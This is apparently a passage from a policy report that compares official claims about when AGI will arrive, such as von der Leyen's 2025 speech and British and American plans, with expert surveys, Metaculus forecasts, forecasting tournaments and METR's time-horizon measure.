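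Its claim that safety was receiving too much attention is harder to support. Suppose that spending £400 million on the AI Safety Institute would prevent a tenth of the damage from a £50 billion catastrophe, saving £5 billion. The institute would then be worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe by the end of the decade were above 8 per cent. On these figures, it would be well worth funding if "not likely" meant 30 per cent, but would need a better justification if it meant 1 per cent. Because the committee never said what probability it meant, we can't tell from its report whether the government had gone too far.

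The committee itself was wrong to treat safety and opportunity as rivals for ministers' attention, because it recommended measures that served both. More staff for the regulators would have helped both companies and the public. So would clear safety tests, because businesses were reluctant to adopt models whose limits they did not know. The government could have paid for the regulators' support teams and a proper set of warning indicators with a very small part of the £1.5 billion it was spending on computers.

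## Official claims that AGI was near, and where they came from

The Lords committee accused British ministers of having the wrong priorities. In 2025, critics accused the European Commission's president of taking a prediction about AI from the people who sell the technology. The second accusation is easier to check because the Commission later disclosed her sources.

### The speech, the letter and the reply

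In her budget speech of 20 May 2025, von der Leyen said officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only "around 2050" but now expected it "next year". She did not give reasons for either forecast.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out where Ursula von der Leyen's comments on AI came from. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs) reports that the Commission eventually provided statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

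The ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen on 10 November. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported that it had 73 signatories at first. The signatories called the executives' statements marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof" in the letter, which peberanek (2025) reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they asked for a retraction and wanted von der Leyen to assess such claims rigorously in future and make sure that the Commission had independent scientific advice.

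They had a good point about the sources. All three men gain when governments and investors expect a lot from AI, and the letter mentions nobody else the Commission said it had relied on. But no forecast can meet a standard of formal proof, including a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. Some of the coverage also exaggerated what von der Leyen had said. MLex wrote that she expected AI to "reach" human-level reasoning, and Combs described her remark as a statement about superintelligence, which she had not mentioned.

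The Commission's reply was more careful than the speech. A spokesperson said it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ. That claim would have been easy to defend in May and is compatible with the vague word "approach", which the spokesperson did not explain. The spokesperson added, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future," although von der Leyen had named a year.

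It is also unclear whether the executives' statements were the basis for her remark or staff found them later to justify it. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reported that the Commission had answered a request for documents with at least one link generated by ChatGPT. RTÉ did not identify the request, but if it was the one about the speech, staff may have looked for sources only after the ICCL asked for them. The Commission said a person always oversees its use of AI.

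### "Around 2050"

The EU designed its current budget in 2019 and 2020. In 2020, according to Negele and colleagues, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put AGI about 50 years away, using a demanding definition that included robotics. That year, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford as much computation as the human brain or evolution might have needed. Her model gave a 47 per cent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive by 2050. Models that relied more on the general history of technology usually gave later dates. The survey that the White House cited in 2016 had pointed to about 2040.

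"Around 2050" was therefore a fair summary of a very wide range of opinion. It is harder to establish whether EU officials held that view in 2020, since von der Leyen was recalling it five years later.

The bigger problem is that these forecasts were about AI that would match people or transform the economy, while von der Leyen spoke of AI that would "approach" human reasoning. Her 2026 date was a very bold prediction if she meant "match". If she meant something easier, she was comparing an old date for a hard goal with a new date for an easier one, which would explain part of the 24-year change in expectations.

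### "Next year"

Few people expected AI to match human reasoning in 2026. Negele and colleagues found that company heads were talking about AGI arriving within roughly two to five years. Amodei, among the boldest, predicted that AI could perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields by 2026 or 2027, and he stood by this in a later debate with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*.

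People with less to gain were more doubtful. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI about a 25 per cent chance by 2027. Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, had estimated about the same for the late 2020s, and most surveyed AI researchers expected AGI to take longer. These forecasts gave governments reason to take the possibility of AGI in 2026 seriously, but "we expect" normally means "more likely than not". On the stronger reading of "approach", von der Leyen's forecast was excessive, and only the most optimistic company leaders supported it.

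The weaker reading had much better support in May 2025, because the latest models were already doing well on difficult math and science tests. Whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026 depends on which tests you accept.

### An argument about the budget

Von der Leyen's defenders can fairly say that she was arguing for a flexible budget, not making a forecast. She complained that less than 4 per cent of the current budget was flexible. She introduced AI by saying that "we simply do not know what we will be facing next", then turned to storms, floods and heatwaves, which she said nobody could predict.

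She needed only the failure of the old forecast to make this argument. Adding a confident new one made the speech more dramatic but weakened the reasoning, because an institution that has just admitted being wrong by decades has little reason to trust its next date. She could have said that many forecasters now thought human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and that the budget should be able to cope if it did. That would have justified the same flexibility and given the scientists much less to object to.

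### AGI in the AI Continent plan

The charge against the Commission predates the speech. On 10 April 2025, the day after the Commission published its AI Continent plan, Shrishak (2025) accused it in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan* of having "bought into the hype" of AGI. In November, Shrishak and Birhane repeated the claim that the plan had turned speculation into policy.

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) does predict a leap towards AGI, which it describes as "matching human capabilities". It cites no evidence for this prediction, which appears in a section on "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. The plan mentions AGI only once more, in the same section, where it says that progress towards AGI would also require helping companies to grow. Shrishak and Birhane quoted the prediction accurately, but left out the words about matching human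 capabilities, which would have helped their case.

It is less clear how much the prediction affected policy. The Commission placed it just before arguing that Europe would need far more computing power, so the prediction was part of the case for a very expensive programme. The Commission hoped to mobilise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced processors, compared with up to 25,000 in the best of the EU's existing "AI factories". But the Commission also wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers and to support research in fields such as health and robotics, and neither aim requires AGI. Most of the plan is about other things, such as training workers and persuading more companies to use AI, which only 13.5 per cent did in 2024.

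Shrishak himself wrote that the EU had favoured more data centres and more data since at least 2021. If so, predictions of AGI may have given the Commission a new reason to do what it already wanted.

Shrishak and Birhane cited a €7 million project to provide generative AI for Commission staff, and nearly €200 million in Commission payments to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing between 2020 and 2024. These costs do not show that the Commission wasted money because it expected AGI. Most of those payments came before the predictions, and an office chatbot can be good or bad value whether or not AGI is near. Shrishak and Birhane also criticised the aim of tripling Europe's data centre capacity, but the Commission justified that on the grounds that Europe lagged behind the United States and China.

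The gigafactories are a better test, and the Commission did not build them with much urgency. Euronews (2026) reported that by May 2026, European business leaders were complaining about slow progress and a lack of money. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that with von der Leyen there was "a lot of hype, but not much substance". His complaint was that she announced more than she delivered, not that she had reorganised European policy around AGI.

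### Ben Buchanan's forecast

Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, gave a more cautious forecast in March 2025, about two months after leaving office. In Klein's *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), a *New York Times* interview, he said the Biden administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would not arrive during its time in office, but that the next administration would have to deal with for the sake of national security and prosperity. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reported that he thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade.

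Buchanan's timeline was early but not extreme. Metaculus gave AGI even odds by 2031, and Hassabis gave it even odds by about 2030. A 2023 review of transformative AI forecasts by the research group Epoch found lower odds. Negele and colleagues report that its weighted summary of expert judgments came to about 25 per cent by 2030, and its summary of formal models to 8 per cent. Buchanan was more optimistic about AI progress than either summary, but the evidence allowed a wide range of views.

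The interview's title is much harder to defend than the former adviser's forecast. Nobody in government could know that AGI was coming, and his expectation was not the government's position. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, similarly objected that Klein, the interviewer, treated AGI as imminent "with too much certainty", though Marcus agreed that it would matter a great deal.

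Buchanan's job does not settle how much weight his forecast deserves. White House advisers can see intelligence reports, which would be a good reason to trust them more than outsiders. But they also talk to company heads, and an adviser who mostly repeats them adds no new evidence.

Buchanan also described preparing for an event he expected after his term. By the standard set out earlier, such preparation could be reasonable even if he was wrong about the date. The hard part is deciding what to prepare. Understanding AI observed that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked what that would mean.

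### Why the American plan does not mention AGI

The next administration did not adopt Buchanan's language. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) does not mention AGI. Reviewers with quite different interests noticed the omission. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, a fairly positive review, said the plan "conspicuously avoids" the subject. AEI's *Trump's new AI plan is necessary but insufficient* expressed concern that this left the country exposed to AI that might one day outthink its makers. An Insurance Journal opinion piece, *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), argued that such systems would make it even harder to understand how AI reaches its decisions.

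At the start of America's AI Action Plan, President Trump wrote that the new technologies could "reshape the global balance of power" and called American dominance in them a national security imperative. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi pointed out that the administration went on to describe a race for AI dominance and compare it to the space race.

Leaving AGI out of the plan let the administration set tasks for officials without first deciding how close AGI was or what the term meant. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* counted 103 recommendations and described them as near-term goals that the government could carry out. But the plan doesn't state what the administration expected AI to be able to do by, say, 2028, so readers cannot hold it to a forecast.

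How often officials mention AGI is therefore a poor guide to their policy. The Commission used the term twice and the White House never used it, yet both wanted much more computing infrastructure, and the White House was at least as ambitious as the Commission.

### What to do with an interested source

A company head can profit from a claim that is true. But if they would probably have made the claim even if it were false, Bayes' rule implies that it should change an official's mind only a little.

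Suppose an official gives AI a 10 per cent chance of matching human reasoning within two years, and then somebody says that it will.

| Who says so | Chance of saying so if it is true | Chance of saying so if it is false | Official's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who almost always says so | 95 per cent | 80 per cent | 12 per cent |
| An executive who is harder to convince | 95 per cent | 50 per cent | 17 per cent |
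| A cautious independent expert | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 40 per cent |

Predictions from three of the most eager executives would raise the estimate only to about 16 per cent, even if they had reached their views separately. Amodei, Altman and Huang work in the same industry and hear much of the same news, so their agreement probably counts for less. An eager executive's refusal to make the prediction is more informative, and would lower the estimate to about 3 per cent. It is therefore worth paying attention when Hassabis, who also runs a leading AI developer, gives a later date than Amodei.

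Officials can also check an executive's record. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of companies' code by the end of the year. Fortune's *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (2025) reported in December that he had retreated slightly, saying he had never meant that companies would use the code without human checks, and that his prediction was not far off for Anthropic itself. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers, so he seems to have been right about the direction but to have expected other companies to follow too soon. Officials could reasonably expect the same mistake in his other forecasts.

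Company heads have a better overall record than their critics suggest. Negele and colleagues acknowledge the heads' incentives, but note that they can see models before release and were fairly accurate about earlier jumps in ability. Todd thought the heads were probably too optimistic by several years, not decades. Surveyed AI researchers have less to gain, but AI progress has repeatedly surprised them and some of their answers contradict one another. An official who ignored the companies altogether would have lost useful information.

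The executives' reasons matter more than their dates. Amodei expected that AI able to write code and do research would speed up its own improvement. Hassabis replied that a computer can quickly check an answer in coding or mathematics, while checking one in the natural sciences often requires an experiment. Officials can ask independent scientists which man has the better argument without having to trust either of them.

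### The evidence the Commission could have used

The Commission had a better source than three company heads. The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, drew on experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Von der Leyen's staff could have asked the EU's nominee whether "next year" was a fair summary.

They could also have used estimates that researchers outside the companies had published by 2024 of how fast the inputs to AI were growing. Negele and colleagues cite figures showing that the computing power used to train the leading models grew about fivefold a year. Better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, equivalent to a further 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplying the two gives about 14, close to the 15-fold yearly growth in "effective compute" that Negele and colleagues report. These figures strongly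 supported the Commission's later claim that AI was improving faster than older forecasts had suggested, but they could not show when AI would match human reasoning.

CADE's summary of the scientists' letter overstated the case against AGI being near. According to CADE, the signatories stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. The data did not support a confident prediction of AGI in 2026, but by May 2025 they supported a substantial chance of it within several years. A minister who read only the letter might have concluded there was nothing to prepare for.

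After von der Leyen repeated the prediction, Centre for Future Generations' *AI labour shocks* quoted her to show that rapid progress had surprised even senior policymakers. This use is fair, because she did admit surprise. But a reader could easily mistake the quotation for official confirmation of what the companies had been saying. The Commission had relied on those same companies, so her repeating the prediction added no evidence for it.

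### What these cases can show

The critics Shrishak and Birhane found another example in a speech by Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who said that machines now "surpass humans in what previously made us unique: our intelligence". They noted that he gave no evidence and that he endorsed Huang in the same speech. His claim was even stronger than von der Leyen's, because he was describing the present.

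These examples show that some senior politicians made claims about AI that went beyond their evidence. They don't show how common this was, because the critics chose striking cases and so left out any minister who read the forecasts carefully and said nothing quotable. The details of von der Leyen's case are public only because a campaign group asked for them, and nobody knows what similar requests to other governments would have revealed.

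A single remark is also weak evidence of what an official believes. Von der Leyen's wording became more confident between February and May 2025, and her spokesperson qualified it in November. In June 2026, after a meeting with G7 partners and AI executives, she wrote that AI was developing exponentially, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. The growth in computing power gives some support to that claim about speed.

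To judge governments in general, researchers would need to collect all the AI strategies that governments published in 2025 and record every forecast that gave a date, along with its source. They would also need to identify which spending decisions depended on those forecasts, because building an unneeded computing centre does much more harm than making a careless claim in a speech.

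## What forecasters and surveyed experts expected

Officials rarely put dates or probabilities on AGI, but AI researchers and professional forecasters have done so for more than a decade. Their forecasts are the best way to check whether an official's view was unusual for its time. They are much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded and because most of the forecasters and researchers have underestimated AI.

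### Surveys of AI researchers

The survey that the White House cited in 2016, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, was already a few years old. In 2012 and 2013, researchers asked four groups when "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of existing. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040 overall and among the AGI specialists, and 2048 or 2050 in the other three groups.

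Even the most cautious group's dates do not support the White House's covering letter, which described human-level AI as "very unlikely" by 2036. That group gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2024 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. A straight line between the two gives about 28 per cent by 2036.

A still unpublished survey gave the letter better support. In 2016, 352 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, 21 per cent of those invited, answered questions for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They put the 50 per cent point 45 years away, or about 2061, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Other researchers put it at 2060 in a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). People who answered in both years moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

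*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, run for the research group AI Impacts in autumn 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. The team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047, the latter 13 years earlier than in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

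From 2016 to 2022, the same estimate had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, even though the first scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla all came out in that period. AI researchers changed their minds in the year after ChatGPT, at about the same time as governments. It is therefore hard to accuse officials who updated late of ignoring expert opinion, since they updated no later than the specialists did. Critics can still accuse them of relying on it too much when the scaling results were publicly available.

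The 13-year shift may partly reflect a change of mood. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. But respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not have moved earlier by nearly as much.

### How wording changes the answer by decades

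Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents not to consider whether companies would adopt the machines. They asked other respondents the same question about every occupation. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two questions sound almost the same.

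The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with 45 years for tasks and 120 for jobs. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain it. The people asked about occupations had to consider specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, before they estimated when all jobs would be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have been thinking more about physical work. Only the question about tasks told people to assume science would continue without major disruption.

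The wording of the question also affects forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents named the year in which machine intelligence would become 50 per cent likely, and their aggregate forecast was 2040, 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied an aggregate forecast of 2057, 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the team gave them equal weight.

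A minister in early 2024 could therefore have accurately cited this survey as showing that experts expected human-level AI by 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116, depending on the question. Any of these dates is hard to interpret without knowing what the experts were asked.

### What Metaculus forecasters expected

Metaculus lets anyone submit a forecast and combines the results. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open since August 2020. To count as general AI, a system must meet four criteria, which Longterm Wiki lists:

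- pass a very hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- have general robotic abilities, such as assembling a complicated model car;
- average at least 90 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, with at least 75 per cent in every subject;
- solve at least 90 per cent of the programming problems in a test called APPS at the first attempt.

The forecasters have changed their minds several times.

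| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2060 to 2070 | Not available |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | Not available |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | Not available |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The figure for 2020 is uncertain. Negele and colleagues put it at about 50 years away, while the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026) gives 2060. The newsletter puts the median for February 2026 at 2031, but a Longterm Wiki copy of the page from that month shows 2033, so the newsletter is not very reliable.

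In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a one in four chance of arriving by October 2026. By late October 2025, they had moved that date to 2028, so outside opinion had shifted towards the scientists' view by the time the scientists wrote to von der Leyen. Forecasts have since moved most of the way back, and the latest Metaculus median is only seven months later than the February 2025 median.

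Language models could take over a great deal of office work without being able to assemble a model car, which is one of the question's four criteria. A system that met all four could still be bad at running a project for several months. A government worried about jobs or cyberattacks should care more about whether AI can do office work and run long projects than about when this question resolves.

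### Forecasts that have come due

Researchers can't yet check forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but they can check many shorter-term forecasts. In August 2021, a month before Britain published its National AI Strategy, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests as of June 2022, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that they expected 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and that the best score was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU they expected 57 per cent, and the result was about 68. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video test and somewhat slower on recognising deliberately distorted images.

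The MATH result came out on the last day the forecasts covered. If it had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7 per cent and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But the timing does not fully explain their error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group, to predict the MATH score for 2026, four years later, and 50.3 per cent was near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

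Some forecasters improved within a year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the best MATH score, 69.6 per cent, was well within the range that he and the Metaculus crowd had expected. Forecasters on the original platform predicted the MATH score well but again greatly underestimated the MMLU score.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting politics and economics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results of the first 38 questions to resolve, including four on AI tests.

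| Outcome | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions. Based on the Olympiad result alone, a reader who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the specialists by 79 to 21. The four results aren't independent tests, though, because each depended on rapid progress in language models.

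The participants overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and companies to capture far more carbon than they did. Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasters recruited by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, made better predictions for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast among 421 people was almost exactly right on two of five tests and fairly close on two others. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills, and forecasters expected leading AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned.

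*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' AI forecasts with what happened in the 18 months before its publication in October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that specialists had done somewhat better. Company heads were the main group to expect too much, and he thought their six-month predictions typically took between six and 18 months to come true. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had reason to favour this result, but he also published his own forecasting errors, including the 7 per cent chance he had given AI of solving a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

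In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given forecasts for this, typically around 2054. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American commission of 2021, was one of the few people to predict it. When he did so in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

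### Why good test forecasts do not settle the date of AGI

In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as people who expected it later, so someone can be excellent at predicting test scores and still be badly wrong about AGI. Epoch AI offered a good explanation, which is that some people with late dates expect rapid progress on tests but think the tests leave out most of what makes a job difficult. Test problems are usually tidy and quick to mark, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

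In the 2022 tournament, too, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship to their views on long-term dangers, including those from AI. Officials therefore can't settle the argument about AGI by finding who best predicted last year's scores. But repeated underestimates of AI progress by the same people are still a reason to suspect that their AGI dates are too late.

Some of the disagreement is about methods. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported. The survey had 475 respondents, 67 per cent of them from universities and 19 per cent from companies (AAAI, 2025).

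The question did not ask for a date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2032 if they thought researchers would soon find the missing methods. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Companies have since spent heavily on training models to reason at length and work as agents, which some people might call scaling and others a new method.

Even so, when the European Commission predicted a leap towards AGI in its AI Continent plan, it should at least have mentioned that most researchers in the recent AAAI survey doubted that the route would lead there.

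### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its first large report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that specialists expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast AGI for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The typical specialist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the specialists' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent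 chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Journalists could easily misreport 2050 as the date by which specialists think AGI is more likely than not. Because the typical specialist saw a 20 per cent chance that it would not happen this century, the overall probability by 2050 was only 0.8 × 50, or 40 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent at about 2057. By 2039 it is already 20 per cent, which is easily enough to justify the kind of cheap preparation described earlier. (These sums combine the medians of separate questions, so they are approximate.)

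The question was also about what the panel would later believe, and only indirectly about AI. A forecaster might expect AGI in 2040 but think other panelists will argue until 2050 about whether it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of wording before and had to correct the post that launched the panel, as readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe. A footnote to the 2026 results also defines AGI as AI that beats the best humans, a higher standard than beating nine in ten professionals.

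Part of the survey was out of date before it closed. Specialists expected the best AI to complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models.

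The best-known early forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development and surpass people. Many readers took the title as the date the writers expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A single year can be the most likely one even when more than half of the probability falls on later years.

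Since then, their organisation has mostly forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's forecasts were slightly earlier again, and it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the original story's speed.

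One of the group's methods is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose AI makes programmers u times as fast, and the gain, u − 1, doubles every d months. The time until they are 20 times as fast is then

months = d × log₂ (19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were twice as fast (u = 2) and that the gain doubled every five months (d = 5), which gives about 21 months, or spring 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR measured, the answer would be 33 months, or spring 2029. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, it would be 15 months, or late 2027. The answer changes surprisingly little given how uncertain the inputs are, but only because the formula assumes that the gain keeps doubling.

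An automated coder would not be AGI, though the group expects it to speed up the remaining work. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they are not predictions of what will happen if governments intervene. Officials should bear this in mind. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

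### Who gets asked

Who answers a survey can affect the results as much as how the questions are worded. AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and people who rarely think about AGI are much less likely to fill in such a survey. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10 per cent chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction.

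The AAAI's respondents were mostly academics, who may know less than company staff about unreleased models but also have less to gain from exciting predictions. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others did. In another survey, readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave much earlier dates than specialists did.

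Researchers may also overrate the difficulty of their own work. Grace and colleagues asked people to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over, and they most often named computing and mathematical jobs. Three years later, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI developers.

In 2026 the AGI forecasts of the Metaculus crowd and the specialist panel differed by about 20 years. The difference probably comes from both the definitions they used and the people forecasting, but nobody has asked both groups the same question to find out. The panel's definition covers every desk job, while Metaculus relies on a few tests that AI may pass long before it can do all those jobs. However, the Metaculus question is harder in one respect, because it requires robotic skill and the panel's does not.

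### Officials and outside opinion, year by year

| Date | Official position | Metaculus median for AGI | Nearest expert survey | Compared with outside opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | White House: not "for at least decades" | Question did not exist | 50 per cent by 2040 (2012–13) or 2061 (2016) | Matched |
| 2021 | UK: a long-term risk to watch, no date | 2060 to 2070 (in 2020) | 50 per cent by 2060 (2019) | Matched |
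| 2023 | UK: prepare for dangerous models, no date | Not available | 50 per cent by 2047 | Matched |
| 2025 | Von der Leyen: AI to approach human reasoning "next year" | April 2030 in February, June 2033 in October | 76 per cent doubt that scaling will produce AGI | Ahead |
| Late 2026 | UK: human-level AI by 2030 in two of five scenarios, no likelihoods | November 2030 | Specialist panel: 2050, if before 2100 | Within the range |

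In 2016, the White House was more sceptical about AGI than the survey it quoted, but close to the views of machine learning researchers that year. The American covering letter was too confident, though "at least decades" was a fair summary of expert opinion.

British ministers in 2021 were, if anything, slightly ahead of expert opinion on AGI. Few specialists expected it before the middle of the century, but the government still promised to watch for it.

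By late 2023, the British government was preparing for very capable models without predicting AGI. This was consistent with researchers' forecasts that year, which put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. Parliament was a little behind. In February 2024, the Lords committee used surveys that put the 10 per cent date at 2035, although Grace and colleagues had published the 2027 date a month before. The committee had probably finished most of its work by then, but the eight-year difference warranted a late correction, because the older date made the committee's ten-year estimate of existential risk look safer than the newest evidence did.

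In 2025, von der Leyen was well ahead of informed opinion if she meant AI that matched people, but close to the forecasters who did best that year if she meant good performance on hard reasoning problems.

The British scenarios of 2026 cover both the Metaculus date and the much slower path that the specialist panel expected. They have also held up better than a single date would have, because the Metaculus median moved from 2030 in February 2025 to 2033 that October and back to 2030 within about a year.

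## What tests of AI systems measured

Checking what officials expected of AI requires comparing what it could do at the end of 2025 with what it can do in December 2026. The best single measure for this is METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes at a given success rate.

### How METR measures AI in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. Its 170 tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person took three seconds to spot which of four files was a certain kind of program, 56 minutes to write a script to convert data from one format to another, and eight hours to make a program for testing stock trades run much faster.

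Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock, making more than 800 attempts that lasted 2,529 hours in total. The average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. Thirteen AI models released since 2019 then tried the same tasks, and software scored the results. For each model, the team fitted a curve that gives its chance of success, P, on a task that takes people time t:

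P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time were about five times shorter than those they could complete 50 per cent of the time, which implies a curve with a slope, β, of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 12-minute tasks, 20 per cent of the time on five-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 17 seconds. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them properly would require many more very short tasks, but the example shows that models are dependable only on tasks much shorter than their 50 per cent horizon.

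The team plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that continued, then sometime between late 2028 and early 2031 AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks half the time.

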